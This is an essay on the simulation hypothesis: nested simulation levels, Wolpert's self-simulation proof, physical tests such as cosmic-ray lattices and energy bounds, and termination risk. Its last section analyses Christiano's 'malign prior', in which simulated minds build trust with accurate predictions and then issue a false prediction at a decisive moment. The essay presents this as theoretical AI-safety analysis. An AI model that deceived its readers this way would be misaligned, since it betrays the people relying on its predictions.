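One of his readers objected that "enough time and resources" assumes away Carroll's point. This seems right. A world at the deepest level could have the same laws as the worlds above it but receive too little computing power. Its people could build Turing machines and understand their own brains, but their largest project would still fail or run too slowly to be useful. We therefore can't infer our level from our trouble with consciousness.

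### Which level we would most likely occupy

Harris argues that even if we assume we are simulated, we have no good reason to think our simulators are in the base world. Suppose that civilisations at level 1, which the base civilisation simulates directly, are as able and willing to run simulations as the base civilisation was. Civilisations at level 2 then outnumber those at level 1 by the same factor as those at level 1 outnumber the base civilisation, and so on for as many levels as the computing power allows.

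Harris assumes that we have seen no glitches, which might count against our living at a deep level. A programming mistake at level 1 can spoil the worlds nested inside that level, and computers in the base world are more likely to run short of power as the levels accumulate. But deeper levels also contain many more worlds. If each world runs 100 others, and 90 per cent of them have visible glitches, each glitch-free world still produces ten more. That gives ten at level 1, a hundred at level 2 and a thousand at level 3, so most people who see no glitches still live at deep levels. Shallower levels would hold more of the glitch-free worlds only if more than 99 per cent of new worlds had visible glitches.

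Harris doubts that we have any reliable way to estimate such rates, and concludes only that we have no reason to place ourselves especially close to the base world. Any limit on computing power still limits how deeply simulations can be nested.

If we ran simulations, we would learn that we are not at the deepest level. In the example with 10,101 worlds, the odds would then be 100 to 1 that we are at level 1 rather than in the base world, and the probability that we are simulated would fall from 99.99 to 99.0 per cent. If our simulated people then ran simulations of their own, there would be at least two levels below us, so we would have to be in the base world and the probability would fall to zero. Real civilisations would not know how many levels there are, however, and might conclude instead that there are more than they had thought.

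Harris calls success in running a simulation "evidentially equivocal". If our world is itself simulated, an attempt could fail because the computers running our world lack the power to support another simulation. An attempt cannot fail for that reason in the base world, so success counts in favour of our being there. But it counts only against our being in a simulation with a constraint that prevents further ones. If we live in a simulation without such a constraint, we should expect success.

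To decide between these, Harris considers the risk that simulators would face. Each new layer adds to the load on every computer above it, so a project at level 2 could overload a machine in the base world and end everything at levels 1 and 2. Civilisations that do not know whether they are simulated therefore have a reason to shut down any simulated world that begins to run its own simulations. Harris infers that if we are simulated, we probably live under this constraint, so succeeding in running our own simulated world would be evidence against our being simulated.

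Suppose simulators in Thomas's example shut down 999 in every 1,000 simulated worlds that start a simulation, before anyone inside can see the result. Of the 100 simulated worlds at level 1, an average of 0.1 survive to see their success, along with the one base world. A civilisation that succeeds then has about a 9 per cent chance of being simulated, instead of 99 per cent. But if simulators shut down only half of these worlds, the chance is still 98 per cent, so the argument works only if nearly all simulators are vigilant. Harris replies to similar doubts that advanced civilisations have already survived other dangers, and that each has reason to be careful whatever the others do. These points make caution plausible, but they don't establish how common it would be.

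### A world that simulates itself

In all these arguments, simulations form a branching tree, with the base world at the top and weaker worlds below. Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, questions that picture in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), which proves that a world could contain a computer that simulates that same world, including the computer. A version appeared in a physics journal in December 2025 (Santa Fe Institute, *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis*), and Wolpert revised the original paper in March 2026.

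The proof divides a universe into a computer and everything else, which Wolpert calls the environment. It makes three main assumptions:

- The universe changes in discrete steps by deterministic laws, and a Turing machine can compute how it changes.
- The computer can run any program, and its memory can grow by any finite amount as often as necessary.
- The environment has a finite number of possible states, and the computer receives a complete description of its starting state.

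One universe simulates another if, for any starting state and any length of time, its computer eventually stops with a full description of the other universe at that later time. It follows from these definitions that a universe with such a computer can simulate any universe whose laws a Turing machine can compute. The hard case is a universe that simulates itself, because its computer would have to simulate a computer that simulates a computer, and the task seems never to end.

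Wolpert solves this with Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, which says that a program can use its own complete text as data. A simple example is a program that prints an exact copy of itself. It stores most of its text as data and uses that data twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy, so it does not need an endless series of copies inside copies.

In general, let f(w, n) be anything that a Turing machine can compute from some data w and a program n. The theorem guarantees that there is a particular program n* that satisfies

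output of n* on w = f(w, n*) for every w.

Wolpert lets w be the starting state of the environment, and chooses f(w, n) to be the state of the whole universe after a time t if the computer starts with the program n. When the computer runs n* on w, it therefore produces the state of its own universe at time t, because it started with n*. A Turing machine can construct n* from the laws of the universe and the chosen t.

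Suppose you start such a program on a laptop at noon to compute the state of the universe at 12:01. The laptop might finish at three o'clock. Its output describes everything at 12:01, including you, the room and the laptop's own memory partway through the calculation.

In one of Wolpert's simplest versions, the laptop only counts the steps until 12:01, so its memory at that moment is easy to write down. Afterwards, the laptop calculates how the environment changed between noon and 12:01 and adds the result to the record of its own state. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating, but shows that a program can also calculate throughout and produce a series of later states of the universe, each after it has occurred.

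The delay is unavoidable. If the laptop had finished by 12:01, its memory would then contain a full description of the universe at 12:01. That description would include the memory's own contents as well as the state of the environment, so it would be longer than itself, which is impossible.

### Loops between worlds

Wolpert represents simulations as a graph in which each point is a universe, and an arrow runs from one universe to another if the first can simulate the second. If A can simulate B and B can simulate C, then A can simulate C. The arrows can also form loops, because a universe can simulate itself and two universes can simulate each other. Several universes can simulate the same one. If every universe in a set has computable laws and contains a universal computer, each can simulate all the others, so no universe is above or below any other.

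Wolpert believes that this disproves the premise that each level of simulation must be computationally weaker than the one above, and so refutes the argument for a deepest level. It does disprove the premise if "weaker" is meant as in the theory of computation, where one machine is weaker than another if it could never compute some of the things the other can, even with unlimited time and memory. In this sense, an old laptop with enough extra memory is as powerful as a supercomputer.

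Carroll's argument concerns how much computing a civilisation can actually do. If the base world can perform only a fixed number of operations before its energy runs out, all the layers of simulation must share them, so there is still a deepest level that anyone reaches. The theorem places no limit on how long the laptop takes. If the laptop needed a thousand years to calculate each simulated second, its account of 12:01 would arrive after 60,000 years, and the proof would still hold. Wolpert leaves open how the running time grows with the period simulated or the size of the environment, and how hard it is to find the program n*.

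The laptop also needs more memory when it finishes than it was using at 12:01, the moment it describes, because it must hold everything it held then plus a description of the environment. This is not a problem if memory can always grow, but a universe with a fixed supply would eventually run out.

Wolpert acknowledges that the laws of our universe may not satisfy the assumptions, and does not claim that anyone could build such a machine here. Quantum mechanics forbids exactly copying an unknown quantum state, and Wolpert asks whether this rules out self-simulation at that level of detail. One proposal for further work is to keep an arrow between two universes in the graph only if the simulation is fast enough. The resulting graph would be more relevant to deciding where most simulated people live, but nobody has worked out what it looks like.

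Self-simulation also makes it unclear how many times to count ourselves when we calculate the chance that we are simulated. If we were running a simulation of ourselves, the people inside would be exactly like us, and Wolpert considers it meaningless to ask which of them is really us. Wolpert speaks of infinitely many simulations within simulations, but a computer that has run for a finite time can have completed only finitely many of them. Someone willing to count identical copies could therefore still use the indifference principle at any given stage.

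Exact copies would also change what a civilisation learns by running simulations. Suppose that the only worlds are one base world and exact copies of it. The base civilisation is certain to find simulations in its world, and the people in a copy do too if their simulation runs long enough. The likelihood ratio in favour of being simulated is then the share of copies that run that long. This share cannot be greater than 1, so finding simulations would never raise a civilisation's odds of being simulated.

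## What evidence inside a simulated world could show

Simulated people could search their world for signs of the computer running it, without running any simulations themselves. But if the simulation exactly reproduces an unsimulated world, every observation is equally likely in both. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, and no amount of data changes the odds that they are simulated.

Two worlds can look the same from inside even though only one runs on a computer. If they do, the evidence inside them has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the prior odds unchanged instead of reducing them to zero. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) therefore goes too far when it concludes that the simulation hypothesis seems useless unless somebody finds a "bug" in reality, and when it argues that two worlds nobody can tell apart are identical.

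Observations can also change how many simulations we should expect to exist. Bostrom notes that if we discovered hazards that destroy practically every civilisation before it matures, his first proposition would become more probable and his third less probable. The discovery would be evidence against our being simulated, even though an exact simulation of our world would contain the same hazards.

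More direct evidence has to come from something the simulators did differently, such as making a mistake, taking a detectable shortcut to save computing, or sending a message. Bostrom imagines a window popping up to announce that you live in a simulation. Personal reports of "glitches" are much weaker evidence, because people in an unsimulated world also hallucinate, misremember and lie. Suppose one person in 1,000 reports a glitch for such reasons, and real glitches in a simulated world add one report per billion people. The likelihood ratio from a single report is then 1.000001.

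A planned experiment can give stronger evidence, but usually only if it finds something. Suppose 1 per cent of simulated civilisations live in worlds with a defect that the experiment would detect, and the experiment gives a false alarm in one unsimulated world in a million. A positive result then favours being simulated by about 10,000 to 1. A null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, which lowers a credence of 50 per cent to 49.7 per cent. The size of this drop depends on how many simulators would have left something to find.

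### A grid in space

Physicists already simulate tiny regions of space to study the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. They replace continuous space and time with a grid of points less than a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton) apart. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what we would observe if simulators ran our universe in the same way. They assumed a cubic grid with spacing b and one of the simplest methods for calculating how particles behave on it.

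On such a grid, a particle's energy depends on its direction. For a particle without mass, the energy E and the momentum along the three axes of the grid satisfy

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2),

in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal 1. If the total momentum k is much smaller than 1/b, this gives E = k in every direction, as in ordinary relativity. If k equals 1/b, the energy is 7.5 per cent below the ordinary value along an axis and 5 per cent below it along the diagonal of a cube. At a hundredth of that momentum, the two directions differ by only about three parts in a million.

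The best place to look is therefore among the most energetic particles we know, which are cosmic rays from space. Physicists expect few protons to reach us from far away with more than about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts (eV), the figure in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), because faster protons lose energy when they hit photons left over from the Big Bang. Physicists call this limit the GZK cut-off. A grid imposes a limit of its own, since no particle on it can have much more energy than 1/b. Cosmic rays of around 10²⁰ eV do reach the Earth, so the grid's limit cannot be much lower than that:

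1/b ≳ 10²⁰ eV, or b ≲ 10⁻²⁷ metres.

Beane and colleagues put the GZK cut-off at 6 × 10²⁰ eV, about ten times the usual figure, but their rounded bound lies between the two.

If the spacing is close to this bound, the most energetic cosmic rays should arrive unevenly from different parts of the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing is much smaller, the GZK cut-off removes the particles that would reveal the grid. We should therefore expect cosmic rays to arrive evenly whether the grid is fine or there is no grid at all.

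The same bound rules out a grid as the explanation for another anomaly, in the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. When Beane and colleagues wrote, the measured value differed from the theoretical one by about 3.6 standard deviations. A grid with 1/b equal to 3.6 × 10¹⁶ eV could account for the difference, but it would also limit cosmic rays to energies thousands of times lower than the highest we detect.

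Even a cubic pattern in the sky would not prove that we live in a simulation, because space might also be a grid in an unsimulated universe. The likelihood ratio would depend on how probable we thought a natural grid was. Particle physicists have shown little interest in that idea, because it would require many finely tuned cancellations to hide the grid's effects at ordinary energies.

Beane and colleagues expect only the earliest simulations to be crude enough for their test to detect, since physicists' programs now routinely include corrections that hide most effects of the grid. Simulators could also choose a finer grid, but this would take more computing. In the programs that Beane and colleagues examined, the computing required for a region of size L with grid spacing b grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, so halving the spacing multiplies it by about 64.

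"Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation" argues that simulators with finite resources must leave gaps between the points of their grid, so simulated people could always discover them in principle. But a program does not have to store space as a set of points. It can store a perfect circle as a centre and a radius, for example. Bostrom thinks that a uniform grid across the observable universe would be absurdly wasteful, and that simulators would instead use AI to generate plausible sensations from a rough model of each person's surroundings. Looking for signs of a grid in cosmic rays can therefore detect only simulators who calculate those rays from basic physics, on a coarse grid and with crude methods.

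### The energy needed to simulate the Earth

Instead of looking for defects, Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asked whether any computer that obeys our physics could run our world. Vazza, an astrophysicist, starts from a limit on the information that a sphere of radius R can contain if the energy inside it is E:

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

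where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. He assumes that simulators must store this maximum, and that each bit costs at least kT ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at temperature T (k is Boltzmann's constant). For T he takes 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

| What the simulators compute | Smallest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Energy to store it once (joules) |
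|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| The Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁵² |
| The Earth in low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules, and storing a full description of it would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times that much energy. To store a full description of the Earth, the simulators would have to turn all the stars in a globular cluster into energy, and such a cluster is a dense group of several hundred thousand stars. Each step of the simulation would use roughly the same amount again, and after a million steps they would have used the equivalent of the mass of the Milky Way.

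The low-resolution Earth includes detail only down to the smallest scale that experiments have probed. Vazza bases this scale on neutrinos, particles that pass through the whole planet almost without interacting. IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, has recorded neutrinos with energies up to about 10¹⁷ eV, which correspond to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. Storing the Earth at that resolution takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

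The obstacle here is speed. Light crosses one of these wavelengths in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so Vazza estimates that each simulated second needs about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps. Even a black hole, which seems to be the fastest computer physics allows, would take between 1.3 million and 100 million years to compute that second. (The paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but its result in seconds converts to 1.3 million years.) Running many processors in parallel would not help, because they would share the same energy and each would work more slowly.

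The people inside would not notice the delay, but a simulated century would take at least 4 × 10¹⁵ years, about 300,000 times the present age of the universe. This result depends heavily on the length of the steps, however. Vazza also considers steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, and with these a simulated second would take a few hours at most.

A larger problem is that the formula gives the most information a sphere could contain, which may be far more than a useful description of its contents requires. In earlier work, Vazza found that about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits could describe how the large-scale structure of the universe evolves. He replies, correctly, that a simulation without errors on any scale would need much more, but simulators may accept errors that nobody will notice.

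Simulating Vazza's low-resolution Earth requires about 4 × 10⁸² operations per simulated second. Simulating eight billion brains requires about 8 × 10²⁶ by Bostrom's higher estimate. Vazza's figure is more than 10⁵⁵ times as large because it includes the whole planet in detail, whereas Bostrom's simulators leave out whatever nobody observes.

Edge and Brown (2026) responded to Vazza's paper in a commentary with the same title, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, and in Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a blog post that defends the simulation hypothesis. They argue that simulators only have to reproduce people's experiences, and that Vazza refuted a hypothesis Bostrom never proposed. Vazza had anticipated this objection, suggesting that once people share a world and do experiments in it, the computing required soon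 grows to what simulating a planet would take. Simulism objects that he asserts this without showing it.

Simulism seems right on this point, judging by the neutrino example. To satisfy the physicists at IceCube, simulators would only have to produce occasional flashes of light in the detector with the right energies and directions. They could draw these at random from a suitable distribution without simulating any neutrino's path through the Earth. The results would have to agree with other measurements of the planet's interior, but Vazza himself notes that earthquake waves reveal no details smaller than about 100 kilometres.

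His calculation also applies only to simulators who share our physics. He generated a million imaginary universes at random, varying each of six physical constants over 20 powers of ten. In some of them, whose constants differ from ours by orders of magnitude, simulators could run the low-resolution Earth in real time with a modest power supply. According to Simulism, Vazza accepts that we cannot scientifically test for simulators with entirely different laws, and compares us to conscious characters in *Pac-Man*, who could never work out that gravity or a third dimension exists.

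Like Pieri, Bostrom expects simplified worlds to outnumber fully detailed ones, even if simulators had enough computing power to run both. Vazza's result therefore rules out simulators who have our physics and compute the entire planet in great detail.

Some news outlets drew a similar conclusion from 2017 work by Ringel and Kovrizhin, who argued that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers, or produce convincing appearances without simulating those systems.

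### The argument from undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, go further than Vazza and claim that it is logically impossible for our universe to be a simulation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A complete theory of quantum gravity, which would explain space and time themselves, would be a formal system. It would have a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences from them.
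2. Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and can express arithmetic, some true statements in its language have no proof within it.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. Nature must settle these facts, so it must contain something that no algorithm can reproduce. Faizal and colleagues represent this with a "truth predicate", which marks statements as true even if the system cannot prove them.
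5. Every simulation is an algorithm, so no simulation can reproduce our universe.

They also rely on two related theorems. Alfred Tarski showed that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin showed that it cannot prove, of any particular string, that the shortest program that produces it is longer than a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues wrongly take Chaitin's theorem to mean that the system can neither prove nor disprove any sufficiently complex statement. The statement that a particular random billion-digit number equals itself is extremely complex, but its proof takes one line.

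The main objection concerns step 4. In a short paper, *Provability vs. Execution*, the independent researcher Redden (2025) points out that a system can follow its rules without being able to prove everything about where they lead. In the Game of Life, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle down, but any computer can work out the next step. Showing that no algorithm can run our universe would require evidence of a natural process that has to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found one.

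Redden's objection seems decisive. Faizal and colleagues cite real results about undecidable questions in physics, but these results do not answer it. For example, no algorithm can determine for every possible quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up. That theorem is about idealised materials of unlimited size. A simulator could calculate the behaviour of a finite sample step by step without having a method that works for every material.

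For any finite list of measurements, there is a program that outputs it, even if the program just stores the whole list. So no experiment could directly establish that nature had computed something no program can, although experiments might give us reasons to prefer a theory in which it does.

Faizal and colleagues also appeal to an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no algorithm can prove. The usual reply is that we can know that the statement Gödel showed to be unprovable in a formal system is true only if we know the system is consistent. A computer can also prove that if the system is consistent, the statement is true, and people often have no proof of consistency either.

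Even if all five steps were sound, they would rule out only simulators who run algorithms and need to reproduce our universe completely. No one has ever observed the exact microscopic state of a black hole, so simulators could leave it out. And if nature here can do what no algorithm can, simulators might have machines that do the same. (Wolpert's proof that a universe can simulate itself does not apply to such a universe, because it assumes computable laws.)

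By contrast, *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) argues from undecidability that a simulated AI cannot compute certain facts about how its simulation runs. It also conjectures that the problem of proving our universe is a simulation is undecidable. If the conjecture is right, no general procedure can settle the question from the inside. In a particular case, simulated people could still get strong evidence, such as Bostrom's pop-up window.

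### Simulators who respond to tests

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, warns that if people test whether their world is simulated and succeed, their simulators could end it. Simulators who study history would want to run many versions of the past with small changes and compare the results. If people in one version discover that they are simulated, and this changes what they do, their history no longer shows how unsimulated people would have behaved. The simulators could correct this by changing physical laws or people's minds, but that might also make the data useless. They may find it simpler to stop the run, unless they want to study how people react to the discovery.

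Greene compares a test of this kind to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. Surviving gives you weak evidence that the gun is empty, but you can't learn that it is loaded because the shot would kill you.

Survivors may therefore see only null results, however many worlds are simulated. Suppose 1,000 unsimulated and 1,000 simulated civilisations run the same test, which would reveal a defect in 300 of the simulated worlds.

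| What the simulators do | Civilisations that find a defect | Null results, unsimulated / simulated | P(simulated) after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 1,000 / 700 | 41% |
| Stop any world that finds a defect | 0 | 1,000 / 700 | 41% |
| Repair the defect or fake the reading | 0 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 50% |

A null result is equally strong evidence whether simulators do nothing or stop the worlds that find defects, because the same 700 simulated civilisations get that result in both cases. It is no evidence if simulators repair defects or fake readings. Civilisations that get a null result cannot tell from it which policy their simulators follow, so they need a view about the policy before they can judge how strong the evidence is.

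Greene argues that no experiment could prove we are unsimulated, because simulators could program any observation. An experiment could therefore mainly teach us that we are simulated, and Greene thinks that knowledge is worth far less than the world we would be risking. Physicists would not run a collider experiment that was unlikely to find anything and might destroy the Earth if it did. Bostrom agrees that we should probably avoid a decisive test if one existed, though he doubts that anyone could design one. He sees no such danger in philosophical arguments, because unsimulated people would make the same arguments, so simulated history would not diverge from unsimulated history.

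In *Don't Fear The Simulators* (Slate Star Codex), Scott Alexander replies that simulators who would notice us discovering the simulation would also have noticed us planning the experiment. They could fix the defect beforehand or make the instruments give wrong data. They would probably also have run thousands or millions of other worlds that reached the same stage, and it would be strange if they kept destroying those worlds instead of fixing the problem. Alexander adds that the base civilisation probably also wondered whether it was simulated, so a realistic simulation has to include people who ask the question.

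This is a good reason not to fear the tests, but it also means the tests would tell us nothing about careful simulators, who would make sure we got null results. Careless simulators are easier to detect. One of Alexander's readers imagines a graduate student who starts a huge number of runs and looks at the output a day or two later. People in one of those runs could find a defect and survive, at least until the student came back.

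Alexander takes more seriously the risk that running our own simulations might overload the simulators' computers. Greene analyses this risk with the story of Margaret, a computer scientist who can run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, her program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program.

Margaret's decision is evidence about whether she is simulated. If she runs the program for reasons the original Margaret would share, the original has probably run it too, so she is almost certainly a copy and about to disappear. If she decides against it for shared reasons, the original has probably done the same, in which case no copies exist and she is the original. Greene concludes that she should not run it, although some decision theorists think her choice has no stable answer.

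Greene thinks our civilisation may be in a similar position, so that deciding never to run ancestor simulations would give us reason to believe we are unsimulated. Bostrom's answer to Harris applies here too, because a few civilisations that accepted the risk could outweigh all the rest.

### How much a few frames can reveal

If simulators do send a message, simulated people may be able to learn a great deal from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, illustrated this in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim one at a time, about once a second. People treat each change as one bit. After about seven weeks, they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. Another grid arrives every ten years.

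The grids turn out to be successive frames of a film that shows the simulators' world. The people work out its physics as follows:

- After the first frame and years of analysis, two theories remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in a space with five dimensions, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a system of cells like the Game of Life.
- The first 128 bits of the second frame fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and rule out the leading automaton theories. Physicists then look for the laws that govern the movements.
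- The third frame reveals how the movements change over time, and forces a major correction to those laws.
- The fourth frame adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as the theory predicts.

Much later, they realise that creatures in the film are trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that their universe is a simulation run by beings less intelligent than themselves.

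Yudkowsky concludes from the story that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He thinks it might even think of general relativity after a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

In 2023, the pseudonymous blogger titotal rejected this claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The frames give no reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory, and much simpler explanations also fit them.

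Some arithmetic supports titotal. At 30 frames per second, an apple released in the first frame falls about 2 centimetres by the third. At the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are roughly one part in a billion. Over 2 centimetres, that is less than the width of an atom, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is therefore effectively 1.

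The frames do not support Newton's law of gravity over simpler rules either. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, but over 2 centimetres it changes by less than one part in 100 million, so a rule that unsupported things accelerate downwards at a constant rate fits equally well. The shape of the bent blade of grass cannot establish the strength of gravity, because a blade half as stiff would bend into the same shape under half the gravity.

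An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, so the three frames have about 22 million. If every bit ruled out half the remaining theories, 33 bits would be enough to pick one theory out of eight billion. Yudkowsky calls this a limit, since on average a bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A bit may also eliminate none. Nearly all the bits in the frames describe the apple's colour, the background and the camera noise, and none of these help to choose between Einstein's and Newton's theories.

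Infinitely many theories fit any finite number of bits, because any theory that fits can be changed to predict a different next frame. Choosing among them requires a preference for simple theories. Suppose the program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than the program for constant downward acceleration. The universal prior then favours the simpler rule by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and the three frames don't change those odds.

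Yudkowsky and titotal are partly answering different questions. As Yudkowsky says, a mind with enough computing power to list every short theory would have general relativity on its list, along with an enormous number of other theories. It could then work out which observations would distinguish general relativity from the others. A few precise measurements of Mercury's orbit would then be more useful than any number of observations of falling apples.

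In the story, people rule out theories partly by testing them on data their inventors have not seen. They show the first 32 rows of a frame to students who know nothing about the rest, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. This helps expose theories that merely fit the data already collected. But Yudkowsky chose a world whose physics his characters could guess, so their success in seven frames is not evidence that anyone could do so well.

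They also have an advantage over a webcam inside a simulated world, because their film shows the world outside the simulation, while the webcam records only simulated apples. Without a message from outside or a defect in the simulation, even a perfect reasoner who had worked out every law of its own world could not tell from observation which possible outer world was running it.

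## Simulated minds that reason about who reads their output

Simulated people who cannot observe the outer world might still work out what sort of person would be interested in their world. In 2016, the computer scientist Paul Christiano described how they could use that knowledge to mislead people outside. In his scenario, someone predicts a sequence of data with the universal prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs generate worlds with intelligent life. The minds in such a world may ask who would consult a prior that includes their world, and then try to control what that person sees.

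Christiano concluded that the prior is "malign", meaning that minds with their own aims could control its most important predictions. LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists several later versions of the argument and posts that question it.

### Several programs for one prediction

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of such a reader. People collect bits from a sensor and ask for a prediction of the next ones. A person in a sealed room will produce those bits after thinking for a year, so an accurate prediction would give them the answer without the wait.

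Many programs could fit the data. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu lists four that might predict what a person types next:

1. Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings.
2. Simulate the whole Earth.
3. Simulate the whole universe from its beginning.
4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

A program that simulates the universe may be shorter than one that simulates a single room, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the room is in now. But the program then has to locate one keyboard among everything else that exists, which could take many bits.

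Simulating a different universe is the nested route described in the discussion of program length. This route needs extra bits to find the right computer in the outer world. The simulated minds Christiano describes can reduce the number of extra bits, because they want someone to read the result and can put it where a short program would find it.

Xu compares the detour to an invented programming language in which you must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. A program with 1,000 letters would need 10,000. But the language also has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary code. Typing exec takes 40 letters, and you could put the original program in quotation marks after it. The shortest version of almost any long program would therefore use exec and have any security flaws that exec introduces.

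If programs containing such minds have a combined weight 1,000 times that of the program that predicts the data in the intended way, the minds control 99.9 per cent of each prediction. They can predict correctly for years, then make a false prediction when a decision they care about depends on the next bit.

A program that produces misleading output need not be longer than one that produces honest output. The program contains only the laws of a world, its starting state and an output rule, which fixes what is read from that world. The decision to mislead happens inside that world, so the program needs no extra instruction to switch to misleading output at the right moment.

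The minds can succeed only a limited number of times. Suppose the intended program has 500 bits. Every time the prior gives the true next bit a probability of one in a thousand, the intended program gains about 10 bits on its rivals, so there can be at most about 50 such errors, though one may be enough if the decision is irreversible.

### What the minds could work out

In 2021, Christiano retold the argument as a story about a civilisation that lasts an extremely long time, learns everything it can about physics, and finds three kinds of clue about possible readers.

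One is that its physics has an unusually short description in a particular model of computation. In the story, a Turing machine with 22 states can generate the whole world. If the machine uses two symbols, its table of rules has 44 entries with 92 possible instructions each, and takes about 290 bits to write down. The inhabitants think of Turing machines as something that certain civilisations happen to invent, rather than as a natural standard of simplicity, so the short description suggests a connection with a civilisation that uses them.

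The strength of this clue depends on how many models the inhabitants have tried. Suppose unrelated physics has a one-in-a-billion chance of having a description this short in any given model. If they have checked a million models, the chance of at least one coincidence is about one in a thousand. Christiano does not consider the clue decisive, because some other simple structure could produce the same physics.

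The inhabitants have simulated enormous numbers of civilisations, so they also know which models of computation civilisations tend to invent. Perhaps one civilisation in a million defines its universal prior with something like a Turing machine. A world's weight in the prior depends on the machine the reader chooses, so the inhabitants can concentrate on readers whose machine gives the inhabitants' world a short description and ignore the rest.

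The remaining clue comes from simulated histories, which show what decisions tend to rest on such predictions and how civilisations connect the prior to their sensors. Most predictions have little effect, so the inhabitants can ignore those too.

Christiano calls this narrowing of attention the anthropic update. If the inhabitants spread their efforts evenly over 2⁶⁰ possible data sequences, each sequence would get a share of 2⁻⁶⁰. If only 2²⁰ of those sequences matter to them, each can get 2⁻²⁰, a gain of 40 bits. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these guesses would give a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

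The inhabitants can infer from the clues what readers would be like if there were any, but not whether anybody is reading. In Christiano's story, nobody runs the inhabitants' world. The reader only reasons about what the programs in the prior would do, so the inhabitants live in the reader's "imagination" and Bostrom's count of simulated people does not apply to them.

The inhabitants have a reason to act only if their choice makes a difference to what a distant reader concludes about them. Christiano expects many people to disagree with him mainly on this point. He thinks the argument is most robust if readers simulate the early history of some civilisations to see what those civilisations commit to doing. A commitment would then causally affect the reader.

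Xu estimates that it would take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify a world that contains such minds. The estimate starts from the Game of Life, with about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a way of reading the output. The 8 bytes are a guess, because nobody has found a pattern that small that leads to intelligent life. Xu then argues that any program that fits the reader's situation would need at least a million bytes, far more than it would take to specify a world of minds. But a short program can generate a million bytes of data, so that program might be far shorter than Xu claims.

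### Cohen's objection

Michael Cohen replied to Christiano in 2021 that the inhabitants could not know how to affect the output. He pictured a Turing machine with several tapes. The inhabitants' world is a pattern on the work tapes, where the machine does its calculations. The machine also writes to an output tape but never reads from it, so its contents cannot affect the work tapes, and the inhabitants can never observe them.

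Studying physics teaches the simulated minds only the rules for the work tapes, no matter how much they learn. For every machine that writes a 1 in certain circumstances, an equally simple machine contains exactly the same world but writes a 0 instead.

Cohen gave an example with 10 internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, each of which shows a 0 or a 1. The machine can therefore be in 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 different situations. In each one, it might write 0, write 1 or write nothing on the output tape. That makes 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸. If they are all equally likely, the uncertainty about which is correct is

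H = 80 × log₂ 3 ≈ 127 bits.

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the rule. Let p(r) be the probability that rule r is the true one, given everything the inhabitants can know, and let q(r) be the probability that they act as if it were. Then, whatever q they choose,

Σ p(r) log₂ q(r) ≤ −H.

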